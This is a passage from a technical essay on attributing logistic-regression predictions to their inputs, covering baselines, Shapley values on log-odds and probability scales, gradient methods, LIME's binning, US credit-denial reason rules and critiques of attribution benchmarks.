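The baseline also changes global scores. When the baseline is a person with none of the yes-or-no traits, the mean absolute contribution of a yes-or-no input is |β|q instead of 2|β|q(1 − q). The score of the rare condition falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and that of smoking from 0.34 to 0.24. For numeric inputs, moving the baseline far from the centre of the data raises the score. The score for age is 0.38 with a baseline at the mean age of 45, 0.65 with a baseline of 30 and 1.8 with a baseline of zero.

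Subtracting the mean also makes the contributions of categorical inputs independent of the reference category. A categorical input's contribution is the sum of its columns' contributions, which equals the coefficient of the person's category minus the average coefficient over the population. In UBC's house-price model, the coefficient for a moderate slope is $6,950 when gentle is the reference category and $15,306 when severe is. If 95% of plots are gentle, 4% moderate and 1% severe, the average coefficient is $194 under the first coding and $8,550 under the second, so a moderate plot's contribution is $6,756 under both. Gelman's score for a categorical input is twice the standard deviation of these contributions.

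Analysts often use a small sample as background data to save time, which introduces sampling error. With 100 rows, the mean age would typically be off by about 1.2 years, which shifts every patient's age contribution by about 0.05. The sample also has a 13% chance of including nobody with the rare condition. Such a shift is the same for all patients, so it does not affect comparisons between them, but it can change the order of two close contributions for a single patient.

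### Gradient methods give the same formula

Another family of attribution methods, developed for neural networks, uses the gradient of the output. Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case r to the case being explained, then multiplies each input's average by the difference between its values in the two cases. In logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds for input i is βᵢ at every point, so gradient times input gives βᵢxᵢ, the contribution against a baseline of zero, and integrated gradients gives βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). With the population mean as the baseline, integrated gradients equals the marginal Shapley value.

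This is no coincidence. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any attribution method that satisfies three conditions:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.
- Sensitivity: an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

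They prove that for a smooth model such a method must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and the proof is short. Each term βᵢxᵢ can be treated as a model that depends only on input i. Sensitivity requires every other input to score zero for that term, so completeness assigns the whole difference, βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), to input i. By linearity, the scores for the full model are the sums of the scores for its terms.

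Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the result to criticize the conditions as too restrictive. For logistic regression, it also means that if marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients match the coefficients on the log-odds scale, they do so because of algebra, and would match just as well for a model fitted to random numbers. A mismatch is more informative, because it means that the analyst used a different baseline or output scale, or a method that breaks one of the conditions. Conditional Shapley values, for instance, can be nonzero for an input that the model does not use.

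### Reasons for denying credit

Lenders in the United States had to choose baselines long before anyone applied Shapley values to predictions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act. Its *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a credit scoring system to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

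If a factor's score is βᵢxᵢ, its average over a group is βᵢ times the group's mean, and the shortfall is βᵢ(μᵢ − xᵢ). This is the marginal Shapley value with its sign reversed and with that group as the baseline. The choice of group can change the reasons, as in this invented scoring system with a pass mark of 108:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed | Shortfall from all | Shortfall from just passed |
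|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Savings | 20 | 40 | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 26 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 70 | 136 | 110 | 66 | 40 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name payment history and savings if it compared the applicant with everyone, but length of residence and savings if it compared the applicant with those who barely passed. The two methods rank the three factors in opposite orders, and the official interpretation allows either method.

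The comparison with people who just passed is more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time. Its shortfalls add up to 40 points, close to the 38 that the applicant lacked. The comparison with all applicants may show no shortfalls at a lender that refuses most of them, because the average applicant fails there and someone could be turned down despite scoring above average on every factor.

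The official interpretation also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, so a lender can use Shapley values if the baseline is suitable. Ranking factors by coefficient times input is harder to defend, because it compares the applicant with a person whose inputs are all zero. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used that ranking for a logistic regression on 39,239 LendingClub loans, and SHAP values for a tree-based model on the same loans. Their formula subtracts no mean, so some of the difference between the two models' rankings could come from the baseline alone. They correctly describe the coefficient contributions as an exact attribution, but contributions measured from any other baseline would also be exact. They also caution that attribution scores do not by themselves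 establish that an explanation is legally sufficient.

The interpretation also requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. The marginal Shapley value meets this requirement automatically, since an input with a coefficient of zero gets a score of zero. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender need not explain the direction of an effect, so it can give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

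Chen and colleagues tested Shapley values as advice to borrowers, also on LendingClub data. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. Ranking by marginal values lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than ranking by conditional values. But for a linear model, setting an input to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could have done better on this test. The result is also weak evidence about what applicants can do, because they cannot move their age or the length of their credit history to the average.

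Recent changes to the regulation have left these rules in place, so lenders can still choose reasons in either way. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular on explaining credit denials based on complex algorithms and another on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A final rule published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 amended Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule changes the provisions on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but not the section on notices of denial or its interpretation.

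## Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds

Log-odds make the arithmetic easier, but patients and lenders usually want to know about a probability. Post-hoc methods can explain the probability too, but the scores then no longer follow from the coefficients alone, because the curve that turns log-odds into probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

In the four-input example, smoking adds 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which raises a risk of 5% by 5.5 percentage points, a risk of 50% by 19 and a risk of 95% by 2.7. How much an input adds to the probability therefore depends on which inputs come before it, even though the model has no interaction terms. A Shapley value on the probability scale averages amounts that differ from one order to another.

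### What the curve preserves

Part of the log-odds ranking survives if the baseline is a single reference case. Let aᵢ be input i's contribution on the log-odds scale, βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and let g be the logistic curve. Suppose aᵢ is greater than aⱼ. Take any order that reveals i before j, and pair it with the order in which only these two trade places. Let u be the log-odds just before the earlier of the two appears, and w the total contribution of the inputs revealed between them. Over the two orders, input i receives

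[g(u + aᵢ) − g(u)] + [g(u + aⱼ + w + aᵢ) − g(u + aⱼ + w)]

and input j receives

[g(u + aⱼ) − g(u)] + [g(u + aᵢ + w + aⱼ) − g(u + aᵢ + w)]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

[g(u + aᵢ) − g(u + aⱼ)] + [g(u + w + aᵢ) − g(u + w + aⱼ)]

Both brackets are positive because g is strictly increasing. Every ordering belongs to exactly one such pair, so input i also has the larger Shapley value. The ranking of contributions from most positive to most negative is therefore the same on both scales. Each contribution also keeps its sign, because adding a positive amount to the log-odds always raises the probability.

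The order by size is less well preserved. Two inputs that push in the same direction keep their order, but inputs that push in opposite directions can switch. This can happen only with three or more inputs. With two, the Shapley values add up to the change in probability, which has the same sign as the change in log-odds, so the input with the larger push still has the larger absolute score.

### A three-input example

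Suppose the reference case has log-odds of −3, and the inputs A, B and C contribute +2, −2.1 and +4. There are eight sets of inputs that might be known:

| Inputs revealed | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0.047 |
| A | −1 | 0.269 |
| B | −5.1 | 0.006 |
| C | 1 | 0.731 |
| A and B | −3.1 | 0.043 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.953 |
| B and C | −1.1 | 0.250 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.711 |

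Input A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.222 to the probability each time. It adds 0.037 when only B precedes it, 0.222 when only C does, and 0.461 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is 0.271. The same calculation gives −0.212 for B and 0.605 for C. The three values add up to 0.664, which is the final probability of 0.711 minus the starting probability of 0.047.

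B's contribution is larger in magnitude than A's on the log-odds scale but smaller on the probability scale. The starting probability is so low that B can lower it by only 0.041 when added first, whereas A can raise it by 0.222 when added first. The gap on the probability scale can be wide even when the ranking reverses. With a starting log-odds of −10 and contributions of +5, −6 and +13, the first two inputs have probability-scale values of 0.288 and −0.192.

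The odds are a third possible output. They also rise with the log-odds, so the proof covers them as well:

| Output explained | A | B | C | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | −2.1 | 4 | C, B, A |
| Probability | 0.271 | −0.212 | 0.605 | C, A, B |
| Odds | 3.72 | −6.34 | 5.04 | B, C, A |

All three rows have the same signed order (C, A, B), but each has a different order by size. B is largest in size on the odds scale because odds have no upper limit. With A and C known, the odds are 20, and adding B lowers them to 2.5.

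Multiplying every log-odds contribution for a case by the same factor puts the contributions on the probability scale without reordering them. Here the factor is 0.664/3.9, which gives 0.340, −0.357 and 0.681. These values also add up to 0.664, but they are not the Shapley values of the probability. The factor differs from case to case, so rescaling can still change a global ranking. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescaled log-odds explanations of a tree-based model in this general way, and the most important inputs ranked in a different order on the two scales.

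### Averaging over a background dataset

Analysts usually measure contributions against a background dataset, and the signed order is then no longer guaranteed. The marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed with each background row as the reference. The proof applies to each row separately, but the contributions differ between rows, so their averages can have a different order.

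The SHAP library's notebook *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives an extreme example in which changing the scale reverses the ranking of two inputs. Its invented model adds 1 to the log-odds if A is above 0, and 100 if B is above 1.5. The notebook explains a case in which neither condition holds, using 500 random rows as the reference. A scores −0.51 and B −6.0 on the log-odds scale, but A scores −0.113 and B −0.027 on the probability scale. Both inputs push the prediction down, so their ranking could not have reversed with a single reference row. It reverses here because the scores are averages over many rows, and only about 6% of them have a B above 1.5. Each of those rows contributes a value of −100 to B's average on the log-odds scale, but no more than about −0.5 on the probability scale.

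Signs can change too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived approximate formulas for a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. An input at its mean contributes nothing to the log-odds, but it contributes a positive amount to the probability if the average log-odds are above zero. While the input is hidden, its possible values spread out the log-odds, and because the logistic curve flattens at the top, this spread pulls the average probability towards one half. Revealing the input removes that spread, whatever its value. With average log-odds of 1 and log-odds contributions whose standard deviations are 2 and 1, the formulas give the two inputs probability contributions of about +0.07 and +0.02 when both are at their means.

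Kumar and Chandran also simulated a million cases for each of several models. With those standard deviations and average log-odds of 1, the sign differed between the two scales for 10.7% of cases, and the most important input differed for 5.5%. When the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.01, both figures were below 0.3%, because the curve is almost straight over such a short range. The gap between the inputs' global scores was wider on the probability scale. The first input's total absolute score was 2 times the second's on the log-odds scale and 2.18 times on the probability scale. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratios were 5 and 6.4.

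They recommend choosing the scale based on how the model is used: the probability for a bank that estimates expected defaults, and the yes-or-no decision for one that accepts or rejects applications. They acknowledge that Shapley values on the decision scale jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

### Predictions close to 0 or 1

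The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A small change in log-odds therefore moves a prediction at 0.99 about 25 times less than one at 0.5. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this effect in decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. If two redundant cues support a prediction, removing either one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues look unimportant on the probability scale.

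Saturation also shrinks the differences between inputs. If contributions of +4 and +2 raise the log-odds from 0 to 6, the probability-scale values are 0.30 and 0.20, so the ratio between the two inputs falls from 2 to 1.5.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the reader wants to know. Going from 98% to 99.99% changes the log-odds 13 times as much as going from 50% to 60%, but changes the probability only a fifth as much. Log-odds are more useful for weighing evidence, while probabilities are more useful for counting expected cases of illness.

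### The cost of exact values

On the log-odds scale, exact Shapley values take one subtraction and one multiplication per input. On the probability scale, the table for the three-input example needed eight probabilities, and that number doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs would need more than a billion.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved results implying that there is likely no efficient general method for computing exact Shapley values for the probability. When inputs are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so the average can be calculated from them. The values can in turn be calculated from the average output under a handful of altered input distributions. For a linear model, the average output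 is easy to compute because it equals the output at the average inputs. For the probability from a logistic regression, finding the average is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known efficient solution, even when every input is an independent coin flip.

Their proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The connection is easiest to see when the coefficients are very large, because the logistic curve is then almost a step from 0 to 1. The average probability is then close to the share of input combinations whose weighted sum is above zero, and computing that average exactly amounts to counting those combinations.

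Shapley values for the probability can be hard to compute even with a single reference case. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved this for neural networks with logistic units, using a construction with only one unit, which is a logistic regression. They started from voting systems in which members hold different numbers of votes, where it is hard to tell whether a given member can ever change the outcome. They set the weights so that the size of the member's Shapley value would answer that question. For linear regression, by contrast, they found efficient algorithms for marginal Shapley values, even with some kinds of dependence between inputs.

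These worst-case results apply to exact values and depend on coefficients that need many digits. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that for a weighted sum with a yes-or-no threshold, the computation takes manageable time if the weights are small whole numbers. With 15 inputs and one reference case, a computer can evaluate all 32,768 sets. For larger models, software evaluates a sample of the sets.

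Switching to odds also restores efficient exact computation. The odds are a product with one factor per input, exp(βᵢxᵢ), and *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the sum over all sets of inputs with a single integral. A weighted sum over half as many points as there are inputs gives that integral exactly. For logistic regressions with 1,000 inputs, a median of 43 points was enough to guarantee an error below one in a million. But the three-input example shows that odds can rank inputs quite differently from probabilities, so these values don't explain the probability.

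### Average marginal effects

Statisticians summarize an input's effect on the probability scale with the average marginal effect, which is the average change in probability per unit of the input. Mood's remedy for comparing models is a measure of this kind. For a numeric input, the slope of one person's probability is βᵢp(1 − p), so the average marginal effect is βᵢ times the average of p(1 − p) over the dataset. The average of p(1 − p) is the same for every input, so numeric inputs keep the order of their raw coefficients. For a yes-or-no input, the analyst usually predicts everyone's probability with the input set to yes and again with it set to no, then averages the differences.

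Suppose the constant in the four-input example is set so that a 45-year-old non-smoker with an average marker level and no rare condition has a risk of 5%. Then p(1 − p) averages 0.069 over the population.

| Input | Raw coefficient | Average marginal effect (percentage points) | Effect × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 2.0 | 27 | 3.8 |
| Smoking | 0.8 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Blood marker | 0.3 per unit | 2.1 per unit | 1.7 |
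| Age | 0.04 per year | 0.28 per year | 3.3 |

The effects have the same order as the raw coefficients and depend on units in the same way. Multiplying them by the standard deviations puts the condition first, ahead of age, although the condition was third among the standardised coefficients. At low risks the probability curve bends upwards, so a large increase in the log-odds raises the probability more than proportionally. The slope formula does not account for this, so it gives the condition only 2.0 × 0.069, or 14 percentage points.

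Average marginal effects take little compute and always have the same sign as the coefficient, unlike probability-scale Shapley values with a background dataset. But they don't explain individual predictions, and effects can vary a lot around the average. For example, the condition adds about 24 percentage points to the risk of the average non-smoker and 35 to that of the average smoker.

### What the software explains

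According to SHAP's documentation, the library's explainer for linear models multiplies each coefficient by the input's distance from its mean, so for a logistic regression it explains the log-odds. The library's general-purpose explainer, KernelExplainer, explains whatever function the analyst passes to it, so it explains the probability if that function returns probabilities. Two analysts can therefore use SHAP on the same model and get different rankings of the inputs.

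One can check which scale an explainer used by adding a case's SHAP values to the explainer's expected value and comparing the total with the model's prediction. In the three-input example, the total is 0.9 on the log-odds scale and 0.711 on the probability scale. A total between 0 and 1 doesn't show that the explainer used probabilities, since the log-odds total is also in that range.

A logit option complicates the check because it averages the probabilities over the background data and then converts each average to log-odds. The total matches the predicted log-odds, but the individual values need not match the coefficient formula. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds. If the log-odds are 0 for half the rows and 4 for the other half, their average is 2, but the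 average probability is 0.74, which has log-odds of 1.05. With a single reference row, the option reproduces the coefficient formula exactly because there is nothing to average. With more rows, the analyst can compare the explainer's expected value with the mean of the predicted log-odds. A clear difference means that the explainer averaged probabilities.

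## LIME, gradients and benchmarks that use coefficients as the correct answer

In the four-input example, the age of the 57-year-old smoker has two correct scores. One is a slope of 0.04, the amount an extra year adds to the log-odds. The other is a contribution of 0.48, the amount added by being 57 instead of the average age of 45. Some post-hoc methods return slopes and others return contributions, and benchmarks have sometimes evaluated one kind using the other as the correct answer.

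The table ranks the inputs by size both ways for this patient, who has an average marker level and does not have the rare condition.

| Input | Slope (rank) | Contribution against the population mean (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.04 (4) | 0.48 (2) |
| Smoking | 0.8 (2) | 0.56 (1) |
| Blood marker | 0.3 (3) | 0 (4) |
| Rare condition | 2.0 (1) | −0.04 (3) |

Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0, although neither column contains an error. The rare condition has the largest slope, but the patient does not have it, and it accounts for almost none of the difference between this patient and the average.

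### Why some methods return slopes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the outputs around one case, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ in how they alter the case and in the error they minimise. Some add random noise to the inputs. Others multiply the inputs by random factors, which shrink them towards zero or set them to zero. For a linear model, the choice between adding and multiplying determines which kind of score a method produces.

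| Method | How it alters the case | Score for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds vanishingly small noise | slope |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients) | adds normally distributed noise | slope |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | adds normally distributed noise | slope |
| Gradient times input | shrinks all inputs very slightly | contribution |
| Integrated gradients | shrinks all inputs by a random factor | contribution |
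| LIME with on-off switches | switches random sets of inputs off | contribution |
| KernelSHAP (an estimator of Shapley values) | switches random sets off, with Shapley weights | contribution |
| Occlusion | switches single inputs | contribution |

The reason is easiest to see for the on-off methods. Suppose the log-odds are β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus a constant. Each altered copy multiplies every input by a switch ξ that is either 0 or 1, so its output is β₁x₁ξ₁ + β₂x₂ξ₂ plus the constant. The fitted linear model takes the switches as inputs, so its weight for ξ₁ is β₁x₁. If it took the altered values x₁ξ₁ and x₂ξ₂ instead, its first weight would be β₁. Han and colleagues point out that this change to the loss would make integrated gradients return slopes as well. They switch an input off by setting it to zero. If the software fills in the population mean instead, the weight becomes β₁(x₁ − μ₁), the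 marginal Shapley value.

Gradient methods rank inputs in the same order as the raw coefficients, whether they explain the probability or the log-odds. For the probability, each input's gradient is its raw coefficient times p(1 − p), as with average marginal effects for numeric inputs. SmoothGrad averages p(1 − p) over the noisy copies, which also multiplies every coefficient by the same number. C-LIME converges to the same scores as SmoothGrad, according to a proof that Han and colleagues cite. The scores from all three methods therefore depend on the inputs' units, as the raw coefficients do.

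Integrated gradients on the probability scale also ranks inputs in the same order as on the log-odds scale. Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, every input's gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p), so the method multiplies every contribution βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) by the same number, the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. In the earlier three-input example, this rescaling kept input B ahead of input A, while the Shapley values for the probability put A ahead. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can therefore disagree on the probability even when they agree exactly on the log-odds.

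### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among methods, which they call model recovery. If the explained model is linear, the linear model that a method fits should be identical to it. For continuous inputs, methods that add noise to the input pass, and methods that multiply the input by noise fail.

They tested this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 continuous features in 2,938 World Health Organization records. For 100 random test cases, they measured how far each method's scores were from the model's weights and from the weights multiplied by the inputs. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs. A logistic regression on 9,871 applications for home equity credit lines (the HELOC dataset from the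 credit-scoring company FICO) gave similar results.

The experiment confirms the algebra, but the resulting recommendation to prefer the noise methods for continuous data makes sense only if the goal is to find slopes. The multiplying methods also recover the model, but they express it as contributions. Dividing the contribution of a patient's age by the age's distance from the baseline gives the slope, unless that distance is zero. A patient who asks why their risk is above average needs the contributions.

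Another of their experiments shows how easily a test can favour one kind of score. They disturbed the inputs that each method ranked lowest for a neural network, expecting a good method's choices to change the prediction least. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set inputs to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. In a linear model, this is because setting an input to zero changes the log-odds by βᵢxᵢ, while adding noise ε changes them by βᵢε, whatever the patient's value.

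They also prove that when the explained model is more complex than the explanation, no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood of a case. Their theorem does not apply to a linear model, for which one explanation can be exact everywhere. On the log-odds of a logistic regression, then, a slope method and a contribution method disagree because they report different quantities, not because they use different neighbourhoods.

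### How bins change LIME's scores

The LIME software that most analysts run on tables differs from both versions in the table above. By default, it divides each numeric input into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and explains the prediction using the bins the case falls into. For example, an output might be "age above 53 raises the risk". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what this procedure returns when it learns from many altered copies of the case.

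For each altered copy and each input, LIME picks one of the bins at random and draws a value from within it, using a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin. The switch for an input is 1 if the copy landed in the same bin as the original case and 0 if it did not. LIME weights each copy by exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of inputs that landed in a different bin and ν is the width of the neighbourhood, and fits a linear model to the switches. If the explained function is linear, the score of input j is

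βⱼ × (average value in the case's bin − average of the other bins' averages)

The width ν cancels out. The score depends on the coefficient, as it should, and is zero for any input the model ignores. But it reflects only the bin that contains the patient's value, not the exact value.

In the four-input example, the quartiles of age are about 37, 45 and 53. The ages LIME draws in the four bins average 28.5, 41.1, 48.9 and 61.5. For anyone over 53, the score is 0.04 × 22 = 0.88, because 61.5 is 22 years above the average of the other three. The table compares LIME on the log-odds with the marginal Shapley value.

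| Age | LIME score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| 46 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 54 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 1.40 |

LIME's score for age can quadruple at one birthday and then stay the same for the next 26 years. Such jumps can change which input ranks higher. For example, suppose a 53-year-old has a blood marker 0.56 units above average, just inside the top quarter. The Shapley values are 0.32 for age and 0.17 for the marker, but LIME's scores are 0.21 and 0.44. LIME reverses the order because age is just below a bin edge and the marker is just above one.

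The number of bins matters too. With five bins instead of four, people aged 42 to 48 fall into a middle bin whose average is the same as the average of the other four, so their score for age is zero, however large the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten inputs and training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. When they explained the same case with five bins instead of four, all ten scores moved close to zero. They reasonably consider this undesirable, since an analyst would have no reason to suspect that the number of bins had removed a meaningful input from the explanation.

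Their exact formula covers the log-odds of a logistic regression but not the probability, which is what LIME normally explains for a classifier. For curved functions, the width ν matters again. In their experiment with a nonlinear model of wine data, one score changed sign as the width changed. They also found that LIME's scores vary from run to run because the copies are random, although for linear models the average of 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies was close to the formula's values.

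### OpenXAI and the coefficients as an answer key

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark of post-hoc methods. Part of it runs each method on a logistic regression and checks its scores for each person against the model's coefficients. The table gives the results for the first 1,000 test cases of two datasets, HELOC and Adult (census records for predicting income). Feature agreement is the overlap between the inputs ranked highest by the method and by the coefficients.

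| Method | HELOC: Spearman | HELOC: feature agreement | Adult: Spearman | Adult: feature agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 0.363 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.359 |
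| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.003 | 0.188 |

Agarwal and colleagues suggested that such findings could help identify the limitations of existing methods. On HELOC, though, SHAP has the same correlation with the coefficients, 0.291, as gradient times input, which is a simple, exact calculation for a logistic regression. Both methods return contributions, but the benchmark uses the coefficients as the correct answer. The low scores measure how far a person's contributions differ from the coefficients, and a perfect implementation of SHAP would score just as low.

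Integrated gradients is the exception because it returns contributions in Han and colleagues' account but matches the coefficients perfectly in this benchmark. This is probably because the benchmark's version leaves out the final multiplication by the input, so its scores are slopes. If so, a method's name is not enough to tell which quantity it returns.

The signs also suggest that the benchmark computed its SHAP values against a baseline near the bottom of each input's range, such as zero. SHAP's sign agreement with the coefficients on HELOC is 0.195, the same as its feature agreement, so whenever SHAP and the coefficients shared a top input, they also gave it the same sign. With a baseline at the mean, a large share of contributions would have the opposite sign to the coefficient, because many people are below average on any given input.

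OpenXAI also has a measure that does not use the coefficients, which disturbs the inputs that a method ranks highest and records the change in the predicted probability. On HELOC the average change was 0.076 for the gradient and for LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. These results may not be independent support for the slope methods, because Han and colleagues' experiments show that such results depend on how the inputs are disturbed. Noise that does not depend on a person's own value favours slopes by construction.

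In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) object that OpenXAI uses the same correct answer for every person, so the benchmark rewards methods for giving everyone an identical explanation. They ran OpenXAI's code on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and looked for pairs of people who differed in at most two inputs but received different predictions. When age and length of stay differed, the scores from LIME and integrated gradients stayed the same, while those from SHAP and their own method, which fits one additive model to the predictions for a whole dataset, changed. They chose not to report OpenXAI's official marks for their method and used the benchmark mainly to compare running times.

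They have an interest in the outcome, since their method resembles SHAP and would presumably score lower for the same reason. Their objection still holds for explaining why one defendant received a higher score than another, but it goes too far in calling constant scores undesirable in general. A logistic regression adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds for each extra year of age, so a method that reported different slopes for different people would be wrong. This doesn't settle whether raw coefficients should be the reference.

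### Coefficient times input as the reference

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, had already criticised OpenXAI for comparing local scores with a global explanation. They instead compared local scores with βᵢxᵢ, the coefficient multiplied by the person's own value, which differs from person to person. They presented this as a sanity check, because a method that cannot explain a simple model should not be trusted with a complicated one.

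They fitted a linear regression to each of 20 public datasets and a logistic regression to each of another 20. They standardised the numeric inputs, turned each categorical input into one-hot columns and tuned the penalty of the logistic regressions. They explained the test cases with LIME and KernelSHAP, using 5,000 copies per case, and had both methods explain the log-odds. For each test case they computed Spearman's correlation between the absolute values of the scores and of the reference, then averaged the correlations over the dataset. In a blog post about the paper, Rahnama sets the pass mark at an average of 0.7.

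| Model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.258 | 0.212 |

Both methods passed for linear regression on every dataset. For logistic regression, the results ranged from near-perfect to worse than random:

| Logistic regression dataset | Numeric inputs | Categorical inputs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
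| Breast cancer | 30 | 0 | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Haberman | 3 | 0 | 0.695 | 0.461 |
| Spambase | 58 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.223 |
| Heart disease | 6 | 7 | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| Adult | 6 | 8 | −0.086 | −0.061 |
| Seismic | 14 | 4 | −0.197 | −0.236 |

Rahnama and colleagues concluded that LIME and SHAP in their current state cannot be trusted for high-stakes classification. They suggested that both methods struggle either because they fit a linear model to a probability or because logistic regression has a more complex decision boundary than linear regression.

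Neither suggestion fits. The paper's set-up passed the log-odds to both methods, so there was no probability to approximate. The decision boundary of a logistic regression is the set of points where the log-odds equal zero, which is a straight line for two inputs and a flat surface for more. LIME and KernelSHAP receive only the numbers that a function returns. The log-odds of a logistic regression and the prediction of a linear regression are both weighted sums plus a constant, so the methods cannot distinguish the two models or do well on one and badly on the other.

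### What exact Shapley values would have scored

The exact marginal Shapley value on the log-odds scale is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's mean in the background data, and the reference is βᵢxᵢ. The two are equal when μᵢ is zero, as it is for a standardised numeric input if the background is the training set. A correct SHAP calculation with that background should therefore have scored 1 on the six logistic regression datasets without categorical inputs.

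Sampling cannot explain the shortfall. The average output for any set of known inputs is a constant plus the sum of their contributions, so KernelSHAP's regression has no noise. Once it has seen enough different sets to determine the weights, it returns βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) exactly. Consistent with this, SHAP's marks for linear regression stayed constant in a side experiment in the study as the number of copies changed. LIME does have sampling noise, since its copies take different values within a bin, but its bins would keep its marks below 1 even without that noise.

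Several other causes remain, and more than one may have been at work.

The reference scores don't subtract each input's mean, so they measure contributions from zero. Rahnama and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of two yes-or-no inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422. For a case with the values 1 and 0, the reference scores are 0.422 and 0. The Shapley values are 0.211 and −0.211, which are equal in size, because they compare the case with the average of the four possible cases.

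**One-hot columns.** Standardising solves this problem for numeric inputs, but the study doesn't describe standardising one-hot columns, which normally stay at 0 and 1. Most of a person's one-hot columns are 0, and the reference gives those columns a score of exactly zero. Their Shapley values are −βᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of people in that category, so they can be large for common categories. Adult has six numeric and eight categorical inputs. If the encoding produces 100 columns, a person has at most 14 non-zero reference scores, and the other 86 are tied at zero. Shapley values that ranked those 14 perfectly and had no ties among the other 86 would still score only 0.60.

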